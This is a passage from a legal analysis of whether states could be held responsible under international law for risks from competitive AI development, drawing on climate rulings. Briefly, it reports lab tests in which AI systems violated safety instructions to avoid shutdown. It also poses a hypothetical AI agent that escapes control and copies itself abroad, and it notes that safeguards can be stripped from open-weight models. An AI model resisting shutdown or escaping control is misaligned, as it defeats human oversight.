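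Gan finds that if every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 percent. A court that judged care by how much firms devote to safety could miss most of the danger. Gan also finds that when one lab slows down alone, its rivals only partly match the slowdown. This fits the ICJ's point that a combined risk needs a co-ordinated response.

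Newer work casts some doubt on the 2013 result about information. In Gan's model, labs that published all their findings at once would slow to the co-ordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. Gan also cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. A government could not safely use the 2013 result as a reason to refuse disclosure. That result is about knowing who is ahead, not about sharing discoveries or safety tests.

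Other critics doubt that the incentive to race is as strong as these models imply. In the unpublished paper *AI races*, Ord argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very low safety because they have better options, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It accepts that racing sacrifices some safety, but argues that people overestimate the benefits and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. This criticism helps a claimant more than it hurts, because it implies that governments could choose not to race and that their racing influences their rivals.

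### Whether competition has reduced safety work

The models show that competition could make firms less careful, but a court would want evidence that it has. The most direct test so far is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which pairs of volunteers played a simplified game, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their unsafe choices depended on their early habits, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, as well as their taste for risk. This supports the idea that competition can push people towards unsafe choices, but unlike firms, the participants had no regulators, customers or reputations to worry about.

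Expert bodies have reached similar conclusions about the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns of a "race to the bottom" arising from pure competition between corporations and countries, and suggests that rapid international action on shared standards could prevent it. Both statements are informed judgements, given without a measurement of how much safety work competition has displaced.

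Other evidence points the opposite way. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The United Nations panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to a model that could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Restricting access to such a model presumably costs a firm some sales.

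On 29 September 2026, six American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. No Chinese firm signed it, so it can't do much about competition between the United States and China.

This record is hard to reconcile with the claim that racing makes companies abandon care entirely. But it doesn't show that competition is harmless, because nobody knows how much more the same firms would have done without rivals. Companies also set their own thresholds, and no outsider verifies them in a standard way. Safety work could grow every year and still fall further behind what the models require.

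To show the effect of competition, a claimant would look for dated company records showing how long managers planned to test a model, whether they shortened the tests after a rival's announcement, and whether they overruled staff who asked for more time. The argument would fail on the facts if testing schedules stayed the same whatever foreign firms did. Such records may be hard to get. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to co-operate on safety research.

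### Whether AI has an equivalent of the IPCC

In the climate case, the International Court of Justice treated the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, as the best available science, so the judges did not have to choose between rival scientists. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so they can't easily dispute the main findings later. The reports establish that emissions are already causing harm, but the Court said that any specific harm to a particular state needs its own assessment.

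One of two possible substitutes for AI is the International AI Safety Report, whose advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. China and Britain backed the 2026 edition, but the United States, which had supported the previous one, did not. A claim against the United States would therefore rest on a document its government declined to endorse.

The UN panel has a stronger legal position, because the General Assembly created it in 2025 and gave it a continuing mandate. Its 40 members include two from the United States and two from China. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the panel's first report informed a meeting in Geneva that the UN convened for all 193 member states. After that meeting, a government will find it hard to claim that it had no warning.

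But the panel's report is preliminary, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. The members serve in a personal capacity, so the report does not commit their governments, and it expresses a broad consensus that does not commit any member to every point. The General Assembly also excluded military AI from the panel's mandate, although military rivalry may be one of the main reasons governments want to win the race. A court should not treat the agreement between the panel and the Safety Report as two separate confirmations, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, whose report repeatedly cites the Safety Report.

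The firmest findings in both reports concern misuse in cyberspace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that criminals and attackers associated with states already use general-purpose AI in their operations, though it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The UN panel describes a 27-year-old flaw that an AI model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also reports that security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Those fixes show AI helping defenders, but the same ability to find flaws would also help attackers.

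The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. The UN panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of the danger. The Safety Report also finds it difficult to tell how much the need for materials still holds attackers back.

Experts disagree most about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that, according to the Safety Report, experts' views on how likely this is vary widely. The Safety Report concluded that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It used evidence published before December 2025, and models have advanced a great deal since. The UN panel, writing in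 July 2026, focused more on missing safeguards. It found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and cited laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

A defendant state would cite the disagreement about likelihood, and a claimant would answer that the legal test combines likelihood with severity. The claimant probably has the better argument that a risk exists, since the Court asked for the best available science and did not require certainty. A court could also hear its own experts. The UN panel's report should be enough to show that cyber misuse is foreseeable, and it gives serious support to a claim about loss of control.

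This evidence is much less help in showing that the danger comes from several states together. Climate scientists can add up each country's carbon dioxide emissions in tonnes, but AI risk has no common unit. Neither report measures how much one country's firms add to the total risk, or how much they make foreign firms less careful. The UN panel plans shorter briefs on particular subjects and is ready to take on tasks from member states, so states considering a claim could ask it to study how competition across borders affects safety testing.

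## Deciding which states answer for a firm and how much care each owes

Private companies build nearly all the leading AI models, and international law does not normally treat a company's conduct as its government's. Some governments argued in the climate case that they were therefore not responsible for private emissions. A claimant in an AI case would face the same argument and have to decide which governments to name when a single model passes through several countries.

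### Licences, subsidies and orders

The ICJ rejected that defence in paragraph 428 of the text that the UN General Assembly circulated, because a government answers for its own failure to regulate. In paragraph 427, the Court added that a state may also fail through its own positive acts, such as licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels. It said only that such a failure "may" be wrongful, so a licence or subsidy is not unlawful in itself.

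For AI, the nearest equivalent to an exploration licence is a data centre permit, though neither court drew the comparison. In July 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres. But officials who approve data centres usually decide on land, water and electricity, and may not know which models will be trained there. A claimant would have to show that these officials could have attached safety conditions to the permit.

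Public money is a closer match. The French state investment bank, Bpifrance, has invested in Mistral, and in July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A government can ask for safety tests when it funds a developer or buys from it, though doing either is not careless in itself. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in its own 2025 climate opinion that states should make public finance for polluting activities conditional on compliance with national climate rules, according to Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025). By the same reasoning, a contract would count in a government's favour if it required tests and against it if it only rewarded early delivery.

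Orders that repeal or block safety rules are the easiest acts to attribute to a state, because no company is involved. In January 2025, Trump revoked a 2023 order that had made developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. In December 2025 he signed an order against US state AI laws, which The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described as a crackdown. To decide whether a repeal was a breach, a court would ask whether the remaining rules were adequate. A repeal also leaves a dated document that gives the government's reasons. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. A claimant would quote that phrase to show that the government had loosened the rules on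 purpose.

In rare cases, a company's conduct counts as the state's. Under the ILC Articles, it does if the company exercises governmental authority, or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The ICJ interprets control strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not treat everything they did as American conduct. Owning shares in an AI developer would therefore be far from enough. A claimant would need to argue that a company's conduct was the state's only for a project that the government itself directed, such as a secret military model.

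### One model, four countries

Suppose a French developer trains a model in a Norwegian data centre, using chips that a South Korean company made. A criminal in Brazil uses the model to break into the control system of a chemical plant in Argentina, and toxic waste pours into a river. The governments of France, Norway, South Korea and Brazil each had power over part of what led to the spill.

The environmental duty covers activities under a state's "jurisdiction or control". ITLOS interpreted this phrase broadly to include private activities, as well as activities outside the state's territory where international law lets it exercise authority, such as aboard ships on its register. A developer therefore could not escape regulation simply by putting its computers on a ship.

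France is the most obvious defendant. The company decided in France how to test the model and when to release it, so the French government could have required better safeguards even though the computers were in Norway. The claim would be harder to make if a foreign subsidiary had made those decisions. International law generally allows a state to regulate its own companies' conduct abroad, but neither court said how far a state must do so.

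Norway could require the data centre's operator to protect the model from theft and report unusually large training runs. Norwegian officials might know little about what the model can do, but that would only partly excuse Norway, because due diligence includes looking for information. A court would probably expect more from Norway on securing the building and its networks, and more from France on testing the model.

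South Korea regulates the manufacture and export of the chips, but the claim against it is weak unless its officials knew that a particular buyer was dangerous. South Korea would argue that making a chip harms nobody and that the same chip could have been used to forecast the weather. The claimant's best answer is that the ICJ mentioned fossil fuel production, although most of the harm comes later, when someone burns the fuel, often in another country. The Court also said that assessments of individual projects may have to consider downstream effects. But burning fuel always produces emissions, whereas most chips never contribute to a disaster.

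Brazil had no say in how the model was built, so its duty concerns the criminal. It needs laws against hacking and a police force that enforces them, and it should act if Argentina warns it of an attack. A single attack that no police force could have foreseen would not show that Brazil had breached this duty. On these facts, Argentina should concentrate on the safeguards in France and on what the Brazilian police knew.

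#### When a supplier helps another state break the law

A supplier state might also be responsible for aid or assistance. Under article 16 of the ILC Articles, a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful if the helper had committed it. The ICJ treated this rule as customary law in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. According to the Commission's commentary, the help need not be essential but must contribute significantly to the act, and the helper must intend to facilitate it. Lawyers disagree about the intent requirement because the article mentions only knowledge.

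Article 16 does not apply in the example, because one private company sold chips to another. It might apply if the South Korean government supplied chips to a foreign government's own laboratory after learning that the laboratory had stopped testing a model that could attack chemical plants. The claimant would still have to prove that the foreign government was breaking international law. The claim would fail the second condition if the broken rule came from a treaty that South Korea had not joined. It would also fail if South Korea learned of the problem only after delivery.

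In a case about an ordinary export licence, the claimant should argue that South Korea failed to regulate its own exporters. That claim does not require proof that another government broke the law or that South Korea wanted to help it.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are harder to assign to a state. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A programmer in Indonesia downloads them and retrains the model, cheaply and in a few hours, so that it no longer refuses to help hackers. China cannot recall the copies, and Indonesia may not know the programmer exists.

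A court would therefore have to judge the care China took when the model was released. Developers have known for years that users can remove a published model's safeguards, so a government could not easily claim that nobody foresaw this. A reasonable precaution would be to require developers to test the model without its safeguards before publishing it. A court would be unlikely to treat publication as careless in itself, because publication also lets outside researchers inspect a model and gives poorer countries access to it.

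Existing rules can miss both the release of a model's weights and later modifications to the model. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that only published weights for foreign users would arguably fall outside them. Under European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, the threshold is 10²⁵, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

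### A checklist for due diligence

In paragraphs 280 to 300, the ICJ set out the factors a court should consider when deciding whether a government took enough care. The questions below adapt these factors to AI.

1. **Regulation and enforcement.** A state needs laws, administrative procedures and a way to enforce them, and must check that the system works. Can an official stop an unsafe release?
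2. **Scientific information.** A state must actively seek evidence about the danger, and use readily available technology that reduces it. Does the government test models, or at least see the developers' results?
3. **International standards.** These may be binding or non-binding. Do national rules at least match what governments have recommended together?
4. **Capabilities.** Richer and better organised states must do more, and the standard rises as a state's capacity grows. Does the government employ people who understand the models?
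5. **Precaution.** A state may not ignore plausible signs of danger because the evidence is incomplete. What did it do after the first warnings?
6. **Risk assessment.** Someone must assess a risky project before it starts. The state may decide what the assessment contains, and may use a general procedure for similar activities, but particularly significant projects need their own. Does the law require an assessment before a large training run, or only before release?
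7. **Notification and consultation.** A state must sometimes warn and consult others about planned activities that create a risk of significant harm. Does it tell other governments about a dangerous new capability?

The Court thought consultation especially important when an activity significantly affects collective efforts, and gave changes in fossil fuel policy as an example. A government planning to repeal its AI safety rules might therefore have to consult other governments first, if the duty to consult covers AI at all.

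States are separately responsible for breaching their procedural duties, so a claimant can choose to base its case on those breaches. Proving that a government never assessed a risk is much easier than proving that its safety rules were too weak. But a procedural victory may achieve little. In the 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the ICJ found that Uruguay had failed to inform and consult Argentina properly but had not breached its duties to prevent pollution. Argentina got a declaration of the procedural breach, and the mill kept operating.

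### Why the standard is stringent, and how vague it is

Both courts said that climate change requires a "stringent" standard of care from states. ITLOS based this on the foreseeable risk of serious and irreversible harm, and said the standard can be even stricter for pollution that affects other states. The ICJ said that the care a state owes usually depends on its circumstances, but that the overall character of a risk can justify a general standard. It found that climate change poses such a risk because the threat is urgent, affects every state and is "indisputably established".

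Only some of this reasoning applies to AI. An AI disaster could be just as severe and irreversible, and it could affect every state. But the danger is not indisputably established, since experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. A claimant should therefore not argue that AI automatically falls under the stringent standard. It is safer to rely on the more general rule that riskier activities require more care, which ITLOS took from its earlier opinion on deep-sea mining. Under that rule, a court could require a high level of care from a government whose firms build models that can hack into power stations, without first deciding how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

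Critics object that neither court explained what "stringent" means in practice. The courts said a state needs legislation, procedures and enforcement. If all three are required, a state that controls a danger effectively by executive order would fail for lack of a statute, but if any one is enough, nearly every state would pass. Lawyers also read the ITLOS standard differently. *A Commentary on ITLOS' Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, from the British research institute BIICL, interprets it as requiring states to cut emissions to the fullest possible extent. But ITLOS said that the necessary measures vary with each state's means.

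Christina Voigt, the law professor who wrote the Verfassungsblog article, disagrees that the standard is vague. She argues that the courts have turned due diligence from a soft, discretionary idea into a standard that judges can apply objectively, using a detailed list of factors. Voigt was lead counsel for the International Union for Conservation of Nature in the climate proceedings, so she is defending a result she worked for. She is right that a government's own opinion of its efforts no longer settles the matter. But judges who apply the factors must still decide how much care is enough.

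When the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2024 that Switzerland's climate policy was inadequate, it assessed the policy as a whole, so a failing in one respect would not necessarily be a breach. A claimant in an AI case should expect similar treatment and avoid relying entirely on one missing rule.

### The United States, China and France

Applying the checklist to three host states shows that they regulate in very different ways. Whether any of them has broken the law would depend on the duty and the facts in a particular case.

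#### The United States

No federal law requires developers to test frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members had introduced dozens of AI bills. The main federal policy, a June 2026 executive order, created a voluntary system for testing models' cyber capabilities. Participating developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners.

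The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the benchmarks are classified and the order does not publicly define which models it covers. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them, with no outside check. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The system helps the United States on scientific information, because officials can learn what a model does before criminals get it, but it helps less on regulation, because a developer can decline to take part.

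The binding rules come from US states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three with laws on frontier AI. Only California's is in force in late 2026. KPMG says New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's takes effect the same day, but its duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

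All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only each state's attorney general can enforce its law, so victims cannot sue under it. California can fine a large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

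The American Enterprise Institute defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is reasonable under a standard that gives governments some choice in how to meet it. But California officials cannot stop a release just because the published safety plan is poor.

International law treats an American state's conduct as the conduct of the United States. In 1999, when the ICJ tried to delay an execution in Arizona, it said that the state's governor had to comply with the country's international obligations. The United States could therefore cite California's law as part of its national system. Doing so would be awkward because the federal government has "actively opposed" state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

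An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would displace state rules for three years. If Congress displaced those rules without adopting equally strong federal ones, the United States would lose its best evidence of diligence. The courts could also weaken the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's law, unlike California's, applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state, which may help it survive a claim that it interferes with interstate trade.

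Judged by its capabilities, the United States would owe more care than any other state, because its companies build the strongest models and its government has the money and expertise to examine them.

#### China

China regulates more before release, but mostly for other purposes. Under the 2023 measures, providers of services offered to the public that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A government that can keep a product off the market has the kind of control that due diligence requires. But the national standard for these assessments concentrates on a model's output, including politically forbidden content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass and still be very good at finding flaws in foreign computer networks.

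The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, which leaves out much of the work done before release. An amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but in general terms. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons. It is non-binding guidance, but a claimant could use it to show that Chinese officials knew about these dangers.

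China describes itself as a developing country and might argue that it should be held to a lower standard of care. The ICJ left little room for that argument, because the care a state owes depends on its actual circumstances and rises as its economy and capacity grow. China could hardly claim to lack technical skill when its companies are only months behind the leaders. It might more plausibly argue that American limits on chip exports leave its researchers with less computing power for safety tests.

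#### France

France has the most detailed binding rules of the three, though they come from the EU. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate the models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can restrict or withdraw a model, or fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

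The Act excludes military and national security uses. Its duties for general-purpose models depend mainly on putting a model on the European market, so a developer that used a dangerous model only inside its own laboratory might not be covered. The European Commission, not the French government, supervises general-purpose models. Leaving supervision to the Commission may not relieve France of its own duty, although lawyers dispute how responsibility is divided between the EU and its member states.

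France also set up a national institute for AI evaluation and security in 2025 to co-ordinate existing public bodies. A court would expect less from the institute than from its American counterparts, but the institute's small size would not excuse France from using the results it could get through the EU.

| State | Has | Lacks | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A binding transparency law in California, with two more states to follow; voluntary federal tests of cyber capabilities; great technical capacity | A federal law that requires safety tests; a public definition of the models that federal testers examine | Whether American states should regulate frontier AI; whether a general duty of due diligence exists |
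| China | Security assessments before many public releases; official guidance that recognises extreme risks | Binding tests aimed at those extreme risks; clear coverage of models released only abroad or used internally | Whether it owes the same care as developed countries |
| France | Binding EU duties to evaluate models and reduce risks; an enforcer that can withdraw a model | National control over enforcement; coverage of military uses and clear coverage of purely internal ones | How much to leave to developers: in 2023 it favoured self-regulation of general-purpose models |

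### The missing benchmark

The table cannot show whether any of these governments does enough. On climate, the courts could compare a state's efforts with the Paris Agreement, whose parties aim to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. ITLOS said that this goal and the timeline for reaching it inform what states must do, although other factors matter too. The ICJ went further, saying in paragraph 314 that full, good-faith compliance with the climate treaties suggests that a state also substantially complies with its customary duties. A state outside the treaties that does not co-operate in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that its policies meet those duties.

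AI has nothing comparable. Governments have not agreed on how much risk of catastrophe they will tolerate, or on how to measure it. A claimant might argue that a 1 percent yearly risk is plainly too high, but a court would have no agreed limit to compare it with. There is also no global safety regime, so no state would have to explain why it stayed outside one.

The Paris Agreement is an imprecise benchmark because it sets a shared goal but lets each government choose its own target, so the parties have not agreed on each state's share of the effort. Judges can still ask whether a national plan is capable of contributing adequately to that goal. For AI, they would have no agreed goal to measure a plan against, and no agreed shares.

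#### Whether voluntary standards can replace it

In paragraph 287 the ICJ said that the standards for judging due diligence may come from non-binding norms, including recommended technical practices "as appropriate". A state therefore cannot dismiss an AI standard merely because it is not legally binding. The standard could help a court decide how a careful government performs an existing duty to prevent harm, although it would not create that duty.

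The best candidate for a standard of care may be the resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. The United States proposed it and China co-sponsored it, so neither of the two main host states could easily call it a foreign standard. It encourages governments to promote the identification, testing and reduction of risks during development and before deployment. But it excludes military AI, and it doesn't specify which tests to use or what result is good enough.

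At a summit in Seoul two months later, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made a more specific promise. They said they would define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This comes close to the missing benchmark, except that each company sets its own level. A court could fairly ask why a government did not at least make its companies keep the promise.

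Domestic laws are also becoming more alike. New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. These laws make it harder for another government to call such rules impractical, though they are not international standards. The consensus is mostly about disclosure, so a company could still publish a weak framework and follow it.

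Voluntary standards can therefore help a claimant who complains that a government skipped a step. If a government never required anyone to test a dangerous model before release, a claimant could cite the 2024 resolution and ask why. The standards are much less useful against a government that required the tests but accepted a bad result, because none of them sets the level of risk at which the government should have stopped the release.

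Governments would also object that they signed these texts because the texts were voluntary. If courts used them to measure binding duties, states might refuse to sign the next one or remove anything specific from it. The ICJ answered a similar worry by saying that it was stating existing law. That may not reassure a government negotiating its first agreement on how much AI risk to accept.

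## Testing the defence that other states would have raced anyway

A government accused of regulating its AI firms too loosely could argue that stricter rules would have been futile, because one country's efforts are too small to matter if firms elsewhere would have built the same models anyway. It could also make the stronger claim that restraint would have backfired by giving a less careful rival the lead, making a disaster more likely. Courts have rejected the futility defence several times, but the backfire defence is much harder to answer.

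### How courts have answered the futility defence

The Dutch environmental foundation Urgenda sued its government for cutting greenhouse gas emissions too slowly. Until 2011 the Netherlands had planned to cut them by 30 percent between 1990 and 2020, but it then lowered its target to the EU's 20 percent. The government argued that Dutch emissions were a tiny share of the world's and that further cuts would have no measurable effect on the temperature. In *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25 percent.

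The judges held that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges each country to do "its part" against dangerous climate change. If a country could excuse itself by pointing to its small share or to other countries' failures, it could easily evade its responsibility. Ruling out those excuses gives the best chance that every country will contribute. The judges also relied on the carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit before warming passes a given limit. Every tonne avoided leaves more of the budget, so "no reduction is negligible".

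The EU had offered to cut emissions by 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable commitments, and settled for 20 percent when they did not. The Dutch judges still required their government to reach 25 percent. For AI, this suggests that a government may make extra restraint conditional on what its rivals do, but owes a minimum regardless. The judges could identify the minimum for emissions because climate conferences had repeatedly endorsed cuts of 25 to 40 percent for developed countries. They added that courts should impose such a duty only in clear-cut cases, and AI has no comparable agreed figure.

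In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older women told the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed its members to dangerous heatwaves. Switzerland tried the same defence, pointing out that it produced only about 0.1 percent of global emissions. The court replied that each state has its own share of responsibility, which depends on its own capabilities and not on what other states do. It was enough that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", even if the women could not prove that they would have escaped harm but for Switzerland's failures.

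That test is an awkward fit for Switzerland, because it is hard to see how a country with 0.1 percent of emissions could alter the outcome. In earlier cases, governments were not responsible under the same wording if no available measure had a real prospect of helping. Opinio Juris' *Drop in the Ocean?* (2025) interprets the test as whether the missing measures could have meaningfully reduced the harm. That would be much easier to show for the United States or China in an AI race than for Switzerland on climate, because those two countries each host a large part of the AI industry.

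Both cases have limited authority over an AI race because the claimants were suing their own governments under the European Convention, which neither the United States nor China has joined. For a claim between states, the better precedent is Bosnia's case against Serbia over the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide, though it did not find that Serbia had committed it. Serbia had strong influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, yet it did nothing.

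In paragraph 430 of that judgment, the Court said it was irrelevant whether Serbia could prove that its best efforts would have failed. Serbia had a duty to make the effort, and "the combined efforts of several States" might have prevented what one state could not. By the same reasoning, the United States could not excuse a failure to require safety tests by showing that untested Chinese models would have remained dangerous, and China could not excuse the same failure by pointing to untested American models.

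The judgment could still help a defendant in two ways. The Court tied the duty to each state's capacity to influence the people causing the danger, so the American government has a much greater duty to prevent harm by people in California than by people in Hangzhou. The Court also said, in paragraph 431, that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event occurs. A government would cite this against any claim brought before an AI disaster.

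### Why the backfire defence is harder

If one country avoids 100 tonnes of emissions and others respond by emitting 40 tonnes more, total emissions are still 60 tonnes lower. The Dutch government raised two arguments about this kind of offsetting. One was a "waterbed effect", in which a cut in the Netherlands could let other countries emit more because the EU caps total emissions from many industries. The other was carbon leakage, in which companies move to countries with weaker rules.

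The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments, according to the Dutch Supreme Court's summary of its reasoning. The appeal judges reasoned that other EU countries had their own responsibility to cut emissions, and that nobody could assume they would do less than the Netherlands. They also found that the government had failed to show that leakage would happen. They did not say that leakage could never matter, so a government with better evidence could still raise it.

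An AI pause is different because it could make matters worse. Suppose firms in two countries are racing, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The invented figures in the table show what the argument depends on.

| What the first country does | Chance that its firms win | Disaster risk if they win | Disaster risk if the rival wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races without new rules | 60% | 10% | 30% | 18% |
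| Requires better safety tests | 55% | 5% | 30% | 16% |
| Stops, and the rival stays careless | 0% | – | 30% | 30% |
| Stops, and the rival takes more care | 0% | – | 15% | 15% |
| Agrees with the rival that both will test | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the rival stays careless, the first country raises the risk from 18 to 30 percent by stopping. A government could fairly argue that a duty to prevent harm cannot require it to stop in that case, and none of the three judgments contradicts that argument. In the Bosnia case, the Court asked for measures that might have contributed to preventing the genocide, and a measure that makes a disaster more likely does not fit that description. A careful country in the lead might also use its advantage to study dangerous capabilities and prepare defences before anyone else has those capabilities.

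The claimant's best reply is that both governments could use this defence at once. The United States could argue that Chinese firms are less careful, and China could argue that no American federal law requires safety tests. If both defences succeeded, neither state would be held responsible for the race. The Dutch Court of Appeal rejected a similar result because it would leave victims of a global problem without an effective remedy.

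The defence also depends on a prediction about the rival. If the rival's firms had been cutting corners because they feared losing, they might take more care once the pressure eased, as in the fourth row. The racing models discussed earlier partly support this, though they do not show that the effect would be large enough. A court should ask to see what officials wrote at the time, because a government that never studied how its rival would react probably thought of the argument after the disaster. A government deserves a hearing if it did study this and concluded that a pause would be dangerous.

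Even a well-supported backfire defence answers only some complaints. In the example, better tests lower the total risk even though they shorten the leading country's lead. They would do more harm than good only if they cut that country's chance of winning from 60 percent to below 48 percent. With a lead of some months over China, the United States could probably require a month of testing without losing first place. Protecting models from theft delays the leader even less, and it also slows the rival down.

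A claimant should therefore name specific measures rather than demand a unilateral halt. The claim is weak if only a halt would have helped. If the government could have required tests without losing much of its lead, the defence that restraint would have backfired does not explain why it didn't require them.

### The duty to co-operate

The last row of the table has by far the lowest risk, and neither country can reach that outcome alone. A government that says it cannot safely slow down by itself is giving a reason to negotiate. The ICJ addressed this kind of problem in paragraphs 301 to 308 of the climate opinion, which set out a customary duty to co-operate to protect the environment.

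The Court began with earlier cases about rivers. Where a few states share a resource that only continuous co-operation can protect, their duty to co-operate is especially important, and the Court said that this applies even more to the climate system, which all states share. In the text that the UN General Assembly circulated, the main points are these:

- States must take their own measures, as far as possible in co-operation with others and taking account of others' situation.
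- Their good-faith efforts towards collective action, which need not end in a treaty, must be sustained and continuous.
- They have some discretion over how they regulate emissions, but cannot use it to present their effort as "an entirely voluntary contribution which cannot be subjected to scrutiny".
- They must work towards concrete targets, or a method for deciding each state's contribution, and share the burdens equitably.
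- If existing arrangements no longer serve their purpose, the customary duties help to determine whether states must do more, including by making new treaties.

The duty is part of customary international law, so a state cannot escape it by leaving a treaty. *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) gives the example of the United States, which remains bound by customary climate law after withdrawing from the Paris Agreement. If the duty covered AI, a government could not avoid it by boycotting an AI summit.

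It is uncertain whether the duty to co-operate covers AI. The Court based the duty on the protection of a shared resource, and a race between companies isn't one. The analogy fits the solution better than the problem, because a few states must act together to make a race safer, just as a few states must to protect a river. The duty to co-operate also complements the duty to prevent harm. If the duty to prevent harm doesn't apply to AI, a court is unlikely to find that states must co-operate in preventing harm from AI.

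#### What it could require for AI

By analogy with the climate opinion, a duty to co-operate on AI could require four kinds of work, all much less demanding than a unilateral halt.

Governments would have to negotiate about dangers they cannot safely reduce alone. The United States might propose that American and Chinese firms test models for the ability to attack power grids before releasing them. China would not have to accept the proposal, but it would have to consider it seriously and explain its objections or suggest something else.

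States would also have to share information about serious incidents. If an AI agent escaped a Chinese company's control and copied itself onto foreign servers, other governments would need to know quickly what it could do and how to detect it. The Court said that states' ability to prevent climate harm depends on sharing information, and the same is true of harm from AI. A government could reasonably withhold details that would help attackers, such as an unpatched software flaw.

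Verification may be the most valuable of the four, because it addresses the fear behind the backfire defence. A country can slow down more safely if it can check that its rival has too. Engineers from both sides could work out how to estimate the size of a training run from a data centre's electricity use or chip records, without seeing the model. They could start before their governments had agreed on any limit, much as the Court expects states to work on methods for setting their contributions.

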